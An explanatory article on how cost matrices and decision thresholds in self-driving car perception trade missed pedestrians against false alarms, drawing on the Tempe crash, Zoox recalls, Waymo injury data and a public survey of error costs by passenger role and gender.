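# Whose safety preferences should set the cost of perception errors in self-driving cars: passengers, people outside, women and men

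## What goes wrong when a self-driving car misperceives, and who bears the harm?

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver, usually only in areas and weather that its developer has approved. Its software has to identify the road, vehicles and people around it, a step engineers call perception. Perception relies on probabilities and is sometimes wrong. In a perception error, the software misclassifies something in the scene or fails to detect it. Some errors leave a person undetected, and others make the car brake hard for a shadow or a signpost. With a given set of sensors and a given program, developers can usually make one kind rarer only by accepting more of the other, and the two kinds do not always hurt the same people. Someone therefore has to decide how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one person. People disagree about whose safety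 should count in that decision and whose opinion should set the numbers.

### From probabilities to a category

Self-driving cars commonly process camera images with a neural network that performs semantic segmentation, sorting every pixel into one of a fixed list of categories. Before a pixel gets a label, the network gives it a probability for each category, and these probabilities add up to one. A patch of dark street might come out as 50% road, 35% person and 15% vehicle.

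In the usual design, the software that plans the car's movements needs a single category, so a rule has to pick one from the list. The common rule picks the most probable one. In the example that is road, and the 35% chance of a person plays no part in later steps. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues point out in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* that this rule already contains a value judgement. It is the best policy only if all errors are equally bad, so that mistaking a person for road is no worse than mistaking road for a person. For this reason it is called the equal-cost rule. When the network is very unsure, the rule also favours categories that fill most of the training images, such as road and buildings, over people, who take up few pixels. Developers can replace the rule with a cost matrix, a table of numbers for how bad each confusion is. A 35% chance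 of a person may then be enough for the label "person".

Few people would consider all perception errors equally serious. Chan and colleagues treat an unjustified emergency stop as a much smaller harm than an overlooked pedestrian. But Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) observe in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* that the standard scores researchers use to rank perception systems ignore severity. Mistaking a person for a pole may be critical, while mistaking a tree for a pole may not matter at all. The direction of the error matters too, because a child labelled as a dog is probably in more danger than a dog labelled as a child.

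### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a car's software detects people. Suppose a car passes 100 people. Its software detects 90 of them, misses 10, and labels 30 other things as people. The 10 are missed persons (false negatives) and the 30 are false alarms (false positives). Recall is the share of real people that the software detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its "person" labels that are correct, here 90 out of 120, or 75%.

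Now suppose the developers let the software classify an object as a person on weaker evidence. It detects 98 of the 100 people, but false alarms also rise to 98. Recall rises to 98% and precision falls to 50%. The software now detects eight more people but raises 68 more false alarms, and we can't tell from these figures alone whether the change is an improvement.

Chan and colleagues ran a strong segmentation network on Cityscapes, a public collection of urban street images. Under the equal-cost rule, recall for people was about 95% and precision about 90% in the part of the picture where road is the most common category. These figures count pixels, so 95% recall does not mean that the network missed one pedestrian in twenty. Missing the pixels along the edge of a coat is harmless, unlike missing the whole person.

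### Who stands to be hurt

When a self-driving car's software fails to detect a person, the danger is mainly to that person, who is outside the car. People outside the car are in very different positions. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have no metal shell around them, and Mori and colleagues say that car occupants suffer fewer injury accidents than these groups because cars have larger crush zones. People in other vehicles are also at risk, though they are better protected. A swerve or a second collision can also harm bystanders on the pavement.

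When a self-driving car brakes hard for a false alarm, its passengers jerk forward, and a driver close behind may run into it. As a first approximation, misses hurt people outside the car and false alarms hurt its passengers, though actual crashes fit this division less well. Error costs can be set to favour either side. Chan and colleagues built one set around the passenger's safety and comfort and another around the public's.

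### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman, and the agency published the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

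| Seconds before impact | Category assigned | Path predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
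| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, and the software tracked her until the end. But it misclassified her, and its prediction of her path depended on the classification. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as standing still. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed her moving steadily from left to right. It could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only for something it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

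The software also delayed braking to guard against false alarms. When it detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator that this second had begun. Uber told the investigators that it had adopted the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which could cause extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe the delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the system could no longer have avoided the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Without the delay, the car would probably still have hit the woman, but more slowly. The preceding four seconds, in which the software kept changing how it classified her, did more harm. The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator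 was unhurt.

The NTSB named the operator, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause, rather than perception. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk among the contributing factors. But it found that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the failure to classify her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's category changed, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allowed even when it could not prevent a crash.

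### Braking for nothing

Braking unnecessarily can also lead to a crash. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two test cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, within five days. According to the chronology Zoox filed with the regulator, the first car, in Las Vegas, braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it as a motorcyclist behind accelerated, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up fast behind the second car and crossed from its left to its right. The car's software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

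The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. According to its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by the Zoox software contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, NHTSA's term for people such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused injury. Zoox argued that the behaviour was not a defect because the harm was slight and the situations were rare, but in March 2025 it recalled the software, which it had already updated. The recall affected 258 units, according to NHTSA's recall notice (2025).

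Strictly, these were errors of prediction, because the cyclist and the motorcyclist were real and the software misjudged what they would do. But a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there would endanger the traffic behind it in the same way, and in this case that traffic was a person on a motorcycle. The harms therefore don't divide neatly, because needless braking can hurt people outside the car, including some of the least protected.

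Ten weeks after that recall, Zoox filed another for the opposite kind of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a stopped or very slow car that might, in rare cases, move off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. A similar failure had already happened in San Francisco in October 2023, after a hit-and-run driver threw a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over, did not sense her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the kerb, as Slotkin recounts in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*.

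### The injury record by type of road user

Individual cases show how harm happens, but not how often. The largest dataset comes from an operator, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways, and the estimate accounts for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

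| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

An earlier peer-reviewed study from the company, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found similar results over 56.7 million miles, with reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

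Independent evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong overall but weak for people outside the car. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They estimated that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes 81% lower. But their data end in 2024, after about 50 million driverless miles, and include only one pedestrian crash, three cyclist crashes and one motorcyclist crash of that severity, which is too few to draw conclusions about any of these groups.

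Front-to-rear crashes have improved least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Needless braking would show up here if it were common, but the evidence mostly favours the more ordinary explanation that a driverless car can stop itself from hitting others but can do little about the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference falls just short of statistical significance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covered all US operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle. Jang notes that abrupt braking could inflate the number of times they were hit, but sees no sign of it because the cars were not standing still unusually often when struck.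 That is a weak test, since a car that brakes hard may well be hit before it stops.

None of these figures isolates perception errors or fully separates harm to passengers from harm to people outside the car. Waymo counts a crash if anyone was hurt, so the 88 front-to-rear crashes include injuries to people in the robotaxi and to people in the car behind. The robotaxi is also often empty, as it was in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. When the car is empty, the choice between misses and false alarms shifts risk between people outside it, such as a pedestrian ahead and a motorcyclist behind.

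### Weight on harm and weight on judgement

Arguments about this choice easily confuse two questions. The first is how much an injury to a given person counts in the decision (the weight on harm). The second is how much a given person's opinion counts in setting the error costs (the weight on judgement).

People who agree that an injury matters equally whether it happens to a passenger or a pedestrian can still disagree about how bad a hard stop is for an elderly passenger, how likely it is that someone is following too closely, and how many false alarms would justify a one-second delay before braking. It then matters whom the developers listen to. In Tempe, Uber's developers decided whether false alarms justified the delay for everyone on the road.

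A group made up mostly of men might choose different error costs from a mixed group, even though almost nobody would say that a woman's injury should count for less than a man's. Whether it would is an empirical question, and one public survey has collected such costs by role and gender. Giving everyone an equal say also doesn't guarantee that harm to each group gets equal weight. If every respondent has one vote and most imagine themselves as passengers, the resulting costs may favour passengers.

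## How does a table of error costs decide what the car detects?

A cost-based decision rule combines a perception network's probabilities with the cost matrix and picks the category with the lowest expected error cost. Developers can change the matrix without retraining the network, so a car with the same camera and network can detect nearly everyone or overlook many people, depending on the matrix.

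### The lowest expected cost

Write p(y|x) for the probability that a patch of the image x really belongs to category y, and c(k, y) for the cost of labelling it k when it is really y. A correct label costs nothing. For each possible label k, the rule multiplies every cost by the probability of incurring it and adds up the results. It then chooses the label with the smallest total:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\min_k \sum_y c(k,y)\,p(y \mid x)$$

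In an example from *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022), a patch has a 60% chance of being street and a 40% chance of being a dog. Mistaking a dog for street costs 2, and mistaking street for a dog costs 1. The label "street" has an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the label "dog" has one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The rule therefore picks "dog", although street is more likely.

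Multiplying every cost by the same positive number doesn't change which label the car chooses. If the two costs were 200 and 100, the totals would be 80 and 60, and the car would still choose "dog". Only the ratios between costs matter, so people can state them in euros, in points or on a scale from 1 to 10.

The equal-cost rule is the special case in which every error has a cost of 1. The expected cost of a label is then the probability that it is wrong, so the car chooses the most probable category.

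Another standard rule, maximum likelihood, also amounts to a choice of costs, because it makes the cost of missing a category inversely proportional to how often that category appears in the training data. If road fills forty times as many pixels as people do, missing a person costs forty times as much as missing road. Chan and colleagues report that this rule misses far fewer objects from rare categories but produces substantially more false alarms. The factor of forty depends only on how many pixels road and people fill in the training data, so it doesn't measure how badly a car would injure someone.

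### The threshold for reporting a person

With only two categories, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that the patch shows a human, a the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a miss. Reporting a human is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is a(1 − p). Reporting something else has an expected cost of bp. The car should report a human when a(1 − p) is less than bp, which rearranges to

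$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and to 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) bases a detector setting on the same formula. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and the software keeps a detection when its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). Here λ equals b divided by a. This is probably the easiest form to explain to someone outside engineering, who can say "twenty needless detections for one avoided miss" without knowing what an error cost is.

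With more than two categories, a single threshold no longer describes the rule, because the chosen label depends on what else the patch might be. The rule can even choose a label to which the network assigns zero probability, if that label would be a minor mistake whatever the patch actually is.

### Two invented matrices on real street images

In their 2019 Cityscapes experiment, Chan and colleagues ran the network, DeepLabv3+, not only with equal costs but also with the two sets that they had built around the public and the passenger. They called these matrices "altruistic" and "egoistic". They grouped the categories into road, other flat ground, fixed structures, signs and lights, humans, and vehicles, and gave each confusion between groups a cost of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. These entries show the difference:

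| Error | Altruistic | Equal-cost | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person taken for road | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Road taken for person | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Person taken for building | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Building taken for person | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Building taken for road | 10 | 1 | 1,000 |

The egoistic matrix assigns a high cost to missing a building because driving into a wall hurts the passenger. When the car has to choose between road and person, this matrix favors neither, so the threshold for reporting a person is 50%. When the choice is between building and person, the car must be 99.9% certain before it reports a person, compared with about 1% under the altruistic matrix.

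In the previous section's example, the network assigned a patch of dark street probabilities of 50% road, 35% person and 15% vehicle. Under the altruistic matrix, "person" has an expected cost of 2 and every other label has a much higher one, so the car reports a person. Under the egoistic matrix, the expected cost is 18.5 for "road" and 20 for "person", but only 6.85 for "building" and "traffic sign". The car would therefore report one of these fixed objects, even though the network assigned both a probability of zero.

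The table below shows the results for people in the part of the picture where road is the most common category. The last two columns are calculated from the recall and precision measured in the experiment.

| Matrix | Recall | Precision | Pixels missed per 1,000 real person pixels | False person pixels per 1,000 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 2 | 1,429 |
| Equal-cost | 94.98% | 89.87% | 50 | 107 |
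| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 299 | 46 |

On the pavement, egoistic recall fell further, to 54.81%, against 93.93% for the equal-cost rule and 99.86% for the altruistic matrix.

The two steps in this table differ greatly in how many false person pixels they add for each real one they find. Moving from the egoistic matrix to the equal-cost rule finds about 249 more person pixels per 1,000 and adds about 61 false ones, or one false pixel for every four found. Moving on to the altruistic matrix finds another 48 and adds over 1,300 false ones, or about 27 for each one found. Hardly anyone would reject the first step, so most of the room for reasonable disagreement about error costs is in the second.

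Chan and colleagues also counted predicted segments that overlapped no real person, and people the network missed entirely. With the altruistic matrix, the network again detected many people who weren't there and missed almost nobody. With the egoistic matrix, it rarely detected a person but was mostly right when it did. Most of the people the network confused were half hidden, behind a parked car or round a corner. These errors matter because a driver most needs to notice early when someone steps out from behind a parked car.

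Nobody drove a car with these matrices, so their effects on the road can only be inferred. An altruistic car would keep slowing or stopping for people who weren't there, and the traffic behind it would have to react. Chan and colleagues expect that a car with maximum recall would brake so often that it would lose much of its practical use. The equal-cost car would drive more smoothly but would sometimes fail to detect a partly hidden pedestrian.

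The egoistic car would label many people it could not clearly identify as walls or poles. It might still stop for one who stood in its lane, because a sensible planner avoids walls too. But it would not predict that a person labelled as a wall might step off the kerb, much as Uber's software in Tempe predicted no path for an object classed as "other". The car would also detect walls that did not exist. Precision for buildings in the road region was 15.15%, against 80.99% under the equal-cost rule, so most of what was labelled "building" there was something else. These false detections would probably prevent the smooth ride that a passenger might hope to get from this matrix.

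The experiment shows that the choice of error costs can change which people a car detects. It can't show what selfish or selfless people would want, because Chan and colleagues made up both sets of costs for illustration and say that neither is meant to represent the attitude it is named after accurately. Finding out which costs the public would choose requires a survey.

### When the probabilities are wrong

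The threshold formula assumes that the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform in unfamiliar conditions, reports that calibration often fails when images differ from the training data. The scores may then be too high or too low, and the error can vary with the object's category, its size and the region of the image. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that modern segmentation networks are often miscalibrated even in familiar conditions.

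Accurate probabilities matter more for a cost-based rule than for the equal-cost rule. Some methods of correcting the probabilities don't change which category is most probable, so under the equal-cost rule the car's labels stay the same. A rule that compares the probability of a person with a 1% threshold depends on the number itself. If the network estimates that probability at 0.5% when it is really 2%, the car overlooks the person, even though its owners assigned a high cost to that error. High costs for misses also lower the threshold to probabilities so small that developers need a great many examples to check their accuracy.

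Taylor and colleagues measured how much worse a fixed threshold performs when conditions change. They used YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector, with photographs of ordinary traffic. A threshold chosen on clear days to miss no more than 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Choosing a separate threshold for night brought the misses back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Meeting the same 20% limit produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in another collection, photographed in daytime fog, rain, snow and sand. These figures cover all objects, not just people. They suggest that if the public chooses an acceptable number of false alarms per avoided miss, it should expect many more misses at night than by day, unless it accepts a much higher number after dark. Taylor and colleagues have designed software that re-estimates each detection's probability from the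 detector's other outputs, which might ease the problem, but they had not yet fully evaluated it.

### What the rest of the car does with an error

Other sensors and later processing can correct a wrong label from one camera. Chan and colleagues studied only camera images, but they note that self-driving cars also carry radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and ultrasonic sensors. Lidar may detect a solid object where the camera software labelled the area as road, and tracking objects over several frames can fill in a brief miss. These stages can also make an error worse, as in Tempe, where the software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it changed her category.

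*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) studied small mobile robots and separated the errors of the camera tracking from those of the rule that decides when the robot stops. In one recorded pedestrian scene, perception errors accounted for 47.8 percentage points of missed danger. Switching to a rule that stopped more readily cut missed dangers by 8.9 points and raised needless stops by 6.9. The stopping rule made its own trade between misses and false alarms, on top of any made in perception, and could make up for only a fraction of what the camera missed. These robots had a single camera, so the proportions may not carry over to a robotaxi. But a robotaxi's planner also trades misses against false alarms, so the error costs in the matrix are not the error costs of the whole car. For example, a developer could set a high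 cost for missing a person and then undo its effect with a planner that waits for three consecutive detections before it brakes.

### Measuring severity by what the car would do

If a perception error can hurt people only through the car's behaviour, it seems natural to set the error's cost by how it affects that behaviour. But a cost matrix assigns the same cost to missing a pedestrian in front of a moving car, which is serious, and missing one far behind it, which usually isn't.

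*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) works this out for planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility. In its example, a car two metres wide is driving towards a traffic cone that stands two to three metres to one side of the car's centre line, but perception places the cone within one metre of that line. Hitting the cone costs 10 and braking hard costs 5. Driving on would actually cost nothing, but the planner calculates a cost of 10 from the mistaken position, so the car brakes hard unnecessarily. The paper splits such an error mathematically into a part that changes the comparison between the two actions and a part that doesn't. The first part, which is the harmful one, makes up a third of the error in this example.

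They developed this partly in response to an older measure, which scored a perception error by how far it shifted the car's planned path. That score can be misleading, because a car that makes a wide detour around a cone that isn't there loses only a few seconds, yet its path changes much more than that of a car that shifts slightly and clips a real cone.

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure the severity of errors without using a planner. For each missed vehicle, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment to avoid it. For each phantom, they add up the speed the car would have lost by braking for it. One phantom vehicle lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h, though it would never have required sharp braking. Simply counting errors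 can be misleading. One system, CenterPoint, produced more phantom cars than another, AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239 on the same data), but caused a third less needless braking because its phantoms vanished sooner.

Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. Many of the rest were false alarms. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical were not in the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors to examine more closely, but warn against using them to certify safety. The experiments covered only cars and trucks, so the results don't directly apply to pedestrians.

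Planning can also guide perception while the car is driving. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, describe software that first scans the scene quickly at low resolution. It then inserts imaginary objects at different places and checks whether they would change the planner's action. Where they would, the software processes those areas again at high resolution. On three driving datasets, the planner chose the same action as it did with a full high-resolution image in about 98% of frames, while the software processed about a quarter of the pixels. The comparison was with the full image, so the method would still miss anyone the detector misses at high resolution.

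These methods improve on crude costs by taking account of distance, speed and direction, but they still depend on a value judgement. Somebody decided that hitting the cone was twice as bad as braking hard. Kaul and colleagues avoid that decision only by reporting misses in units of braking and false alarms in units of speed, without converting one into the other. A developer choosing between a system with fewer dangerous misses and one with less phantom braking still needs a way to convert between them.

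### Prices from fines, damage and injury records

Costs could also come from records instead of anyone's opinion. In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) filled a cost matrix for ten German traffic signs with estimates, in thousands of euros, of the fines and vehicle damage that follow when a driver acts on the wrong sign. Their rule is more cautious than the one above because it compares labels by their average cost in the worst 10% of cases, not in all cases. It can also delay a decision until the car is closer and the remaining risk falls below a set amount, which was €10,000 in their tests.

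With blurred or noisy images, this rule led to the right driving action nearly 20% more often than choosing the most probable label did. When the image was very poor, the rule tended to select the construction sign, whose prescribed action is to drive slowly and carefully, a sensible response that nobody had to program separately.

There is no such price list for missing a person. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It scores perception systems by weighting each missed object by how soon the car might hit it and how badly the collision would injure someone. For pedestrians, it uses a formula that other researchers fitted to real accidents. According to that formula, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h has about a 3% chance of dying at age 30 and a 29% chance at age 80. Survey respondents could not supply such figures from intuition, so it would make sense for developers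 to give them to anyone they ask for error costs.

But records can only partly determine these costs. A fine reflects how seriously a legislature took an offence. Developers can use injury statistics to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to die, but not to decide how many hard stops should count as much as that death. In practice, engineers may simply choose the costs themselves. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) sets the costs of a detour, a near miss and a collision at 1, 5 and 25, and describes the ratio as "a reasonable engineering judgement", which it may well be for a robot alone among obstacles.

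### Where error costs could enter in current cars

A cost matrix takes effect at the step where software chooses a category, and newer driving systems have fewer such steps. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo has moved from many specialised models, including one just for detecting pedestrians, to a few large ones, and that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands.

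Waymo also trains its system end to end, but the system still produces a description of the scene as an intermediate step. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns. A second component interprets unusual scenes. A third uses the output of both to predict what others will do and to plan the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it. *ML at Waymo* (2026), a set of slides by Paul Tsui, who heads Waymo's machine-learning platform, shows the same flow of objects and embeddings.

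Waymo's cars still produce a list of objects, and error costs could influence what goes on it. It is less clear how much that would change the driving, because the planner also receives the embeddings, which can contain some evidence of a person even when the list doesn't include one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that each object probably comes with a learned vector that encodes more than its category, though Waymo disclosed little about this. Error costs might have more effect on the final check. If that layer tests the path against the listed objects, it would not account for a person missing from the list.

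Tesla's cars no longer seem to use an explicit detection step to drive. Understanding AI reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, said Tesla gave up its modular design partly because "codifying human values was really difficult". According to an unofficial summary of a Tesla talk, posted by Merritt, the network can still list objects, signs and road edges on request, but engineers use these lists for debugging and the car does not use them to drive. If that is right, applying a cost matrix to the lists would change what the engineers see but not how the car behaves.

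The trade-off between misses and false alarms then happens during training. Waymo rewards and penalises its driving model in simulation, and uses another model, the Critic, to flag bad driving. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the faults that the Critic looks for range from breaches of safety and traffic law to uncomfortable braking. These faults affect the interests of both people outside and passengers, so somebody has to decide how much each fault counts. Waymo doesn't give the weights in either account. The public could in principle supply them, as it could supply error costs, but people would have to be asked about driving ("how many hard stops would you accept to avoid one close pass?") instead of about labels.

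## Do passengers, outsiders, women and men set different error costs?

In an online survey by Chan and colleagues, people told to imagine themselves outside the car set higher costs for failing to detect a person than people told to imagine themselves as passengers, and women set higher costs than men. The survey ran from June 2019 to November 2020 and collected 5,045 answers from 520 people. It appears to be the only survey that has asked the public for error costs in a form that a car's software could use. The gender gap is larger and statistically stronger than the gap between outsiders and passengers, but its cause is unclear, and many respondents found the questions hard.

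### How the survey worked

When Chan and colleagues made up their altruistic and egoistic matrices in 2019, they mentioned polling as one way to choose real costs and warned that the answers might differ strongly between cultures. They tried polling in their survey. The website randomly assigned each respondent to the passenger or outside role for the whole survey, then showed street photographs from Cityscapes, each with one object highlighted. The object belonged to one of the six categories used in the 2019 experiment: road, other ground, fixed structures, signs and lights, humans (including cyclists and other riders), and vehicles.

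For each photograph, the respondent set five sliders, one for each wrong category. If the highlighted object was a pedestrian, for example, one slider recorded how serious it would be for the car to mistake the pedestrian for road, and another recorded the same for mistaking the pedestrian for a vehicle. Respondents rated each error relative to mistaking a car for a bus, which counted as 1. Each slider had seven positions, increasing tenfold at each step from 1 ("marginal") through 10 ("nearly harmless") and 100 ("fairly harmless") up to 1,000,000 ("fatal").

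Chan and colleagues chose this steep scale because, in their earlier work, the network's output had changed gradually only with exponential costs of this size. They also wanted to see whether laypeople could set the numbers without anyone translating the question into more familiar terms.

Each answer therefore contains five ratings, for a total of about 25,000. Every rating was about overlooking the highlighted object. Respondents never saw a missed pedestrian and a needless stop side by side. The cost of a false alarm comes from other photographs, in which, for example, a stretch of road was highlighted and respondents rated how serious it would be to mistake it for a human. The ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm, which largely determines when a car reports a person, therefore combines answers to separate questions.

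### Where the groups differed

The table gives average slider positions for some of the 30 possible errors. A position of 4.74 stands for 10^4.74, so people in the passenger role rated mistaking a person for road about 55,000 times as serious as mistaking a car for a bus.

| Error | Passenger role | Outside role | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person taken for road | 4.74 | 5.51 | 4.60 | 5.65 |
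| Person taken for other ground | 3.42 | 3.99 | 3.39 | 4.06 |
| Person taken for sign or light | 3.51 | 3.70 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Person taken for fixed structure | 3.51 | 3.56 | 3.48 | 3.65 |
| Person taken for vehicle | 3.18 | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.22 |
| Vehicle taken for road | 3.97 | 4.71 | 4.17 | 4.47 |
| Road taken for person | 3.72 | 4.03 | 3.73 | 4.14 |
| Fixed structure taken for person | 3.05 | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.28 |

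All four groups rated mistaking a person for road as the worst error. The error cost was about 324,000 in the outside role, six times the figure in the passenger role. Women set it at about 447,000 and men at about 40,000, an elevenfold difference.

On the sliders, these gaps are only 0.77 and 1.05 positions. The gender gap is better described as "eleven times as serious" if respondents were using the numbers, and as "one step on a seven-point scale" if they were using the words beside them. Someone who thinks a missed pedestrian could die will choose "fatal", perhaps without considering whether mistaking a car for a bus a million times would be equally bad.

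The groups hardly disagreed about mistaking a person for a vehicle, and all of them rated it far less serious than mistaking a person for road. They may have expected the car to avoid a vehicle anyway. One respondent thought confusions between objects seemed less serious because the car should swerve in any case, but that failing to recognise a person would be fatal if the car therefore did not swerve or brake. The expectation that a car avoids any obstacle may also explain the odd result that every group rated mistaking empty road for a person as worse than mistaking a person for a building or a pole. A car won't deliberately drive into a building, but it may brake hard for a person who isn't there. Respondents who reasoned this way may have overlooked that a car that mistakes a person for a building won't predict that the person could step off the kerb.

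Some of the gap between women and men may come from how they used the sliders. Women gave higher average ratings than men for 27 of the 30 errors, including many that don't involve people. Setting every slider higher by the same amount wouldn't change the car's behavior, because only the ratios between costs matter. Across all 30 errors, women's sliders averaged 0.31 positions above men's, which is equivalent to doubling every cost. After correcting for this difference, women's cost for mistaking a person for road is still about five and a half times men's. The outside role's sliders averaged only 0.11 positions above the passenger role's, and the same correction leaves its cost for that error about four and a half times the passenger role's. The two gaps are therefore closer in size than the uncorrected figures suggest, and higher ratings overall don't fully explain either one.

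The cost of mistaking a person for road, divided by the cost of mistaking road for a person, gives the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. This ratio is about 10 for the passenger role, 30 for the outside role, 7 for men and 32 for women. All four fall well between the ratios in the invented matrices of 2019, which were 1 for the egoistic matrix and 1,000 for the altruistic one. Respondents in the passenger role rated mistaking a person for a fixed structure about three times as serious as the reverse, whereas in the egoistic matrix the reverse is a thousand times as serious, so these respondents were not egoistic in that matrix's sense. Whether a car using the outside role's or the women's matrix would miss fewer people also depends on the other costs in the matrix.

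Chan and colleagues report the averages but not how the individual ratings were spread. Because the scale stops at 6, women could average 5.65 for this error only if at least 65% of their ratings were at the maximum. For the outside role, the share must have been at least 51%. Some of these respondents might have gone higher if the scale had let them, in which case the true gaps are larger. The men's average of 4.60 is harder to interpret. Most men may have chosen fairly high values, but the average would have been almost the same, 4.5, if three quarters had chosen "fatal" and the rest had left the slider at 1. In that case, a minority of men who misread the scale could account for much of the gender gap.

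### Disagreement between groups and with the equal-cost rule

Chan and colleagues also added up the differences between pairs of matrices over all 30 errors. The total was 4.02 between passengers and outsiders and 3.69 between women and men, although the printed entries for gender add up to 3.64. Between the average of all respondents and the equal-cost rule, it was 14.40. They conclude that people's preferences are fairly similar to one another when compared with the equal-cost rule, which most perception software uses by default.

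It isn't clear what these sums measure, because the entries are not the plain gaps between average slider positions and Chan and colleagues don't explain how they scaled them. For the error of mistaking a person for road, women and men differ by 1.05 positions, but the entry is 0.08. A simpler method is to subtract each group's general level from its average positions and add up the gaps that remain. This gives about 7.2 for role, 6.5 for gender and 13.5 for all respondents compared with equal costs (using the midpoint between women and men for all respondents). The order is the same, but disagreement with the equal-cost rule is about twice as large as disagreement between groups, instead of nearly four times.

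Chance also inflates the sums for role and gender. Even two groups picked at random would differ slightly on each error, and these differences add up because each one counts as positive.

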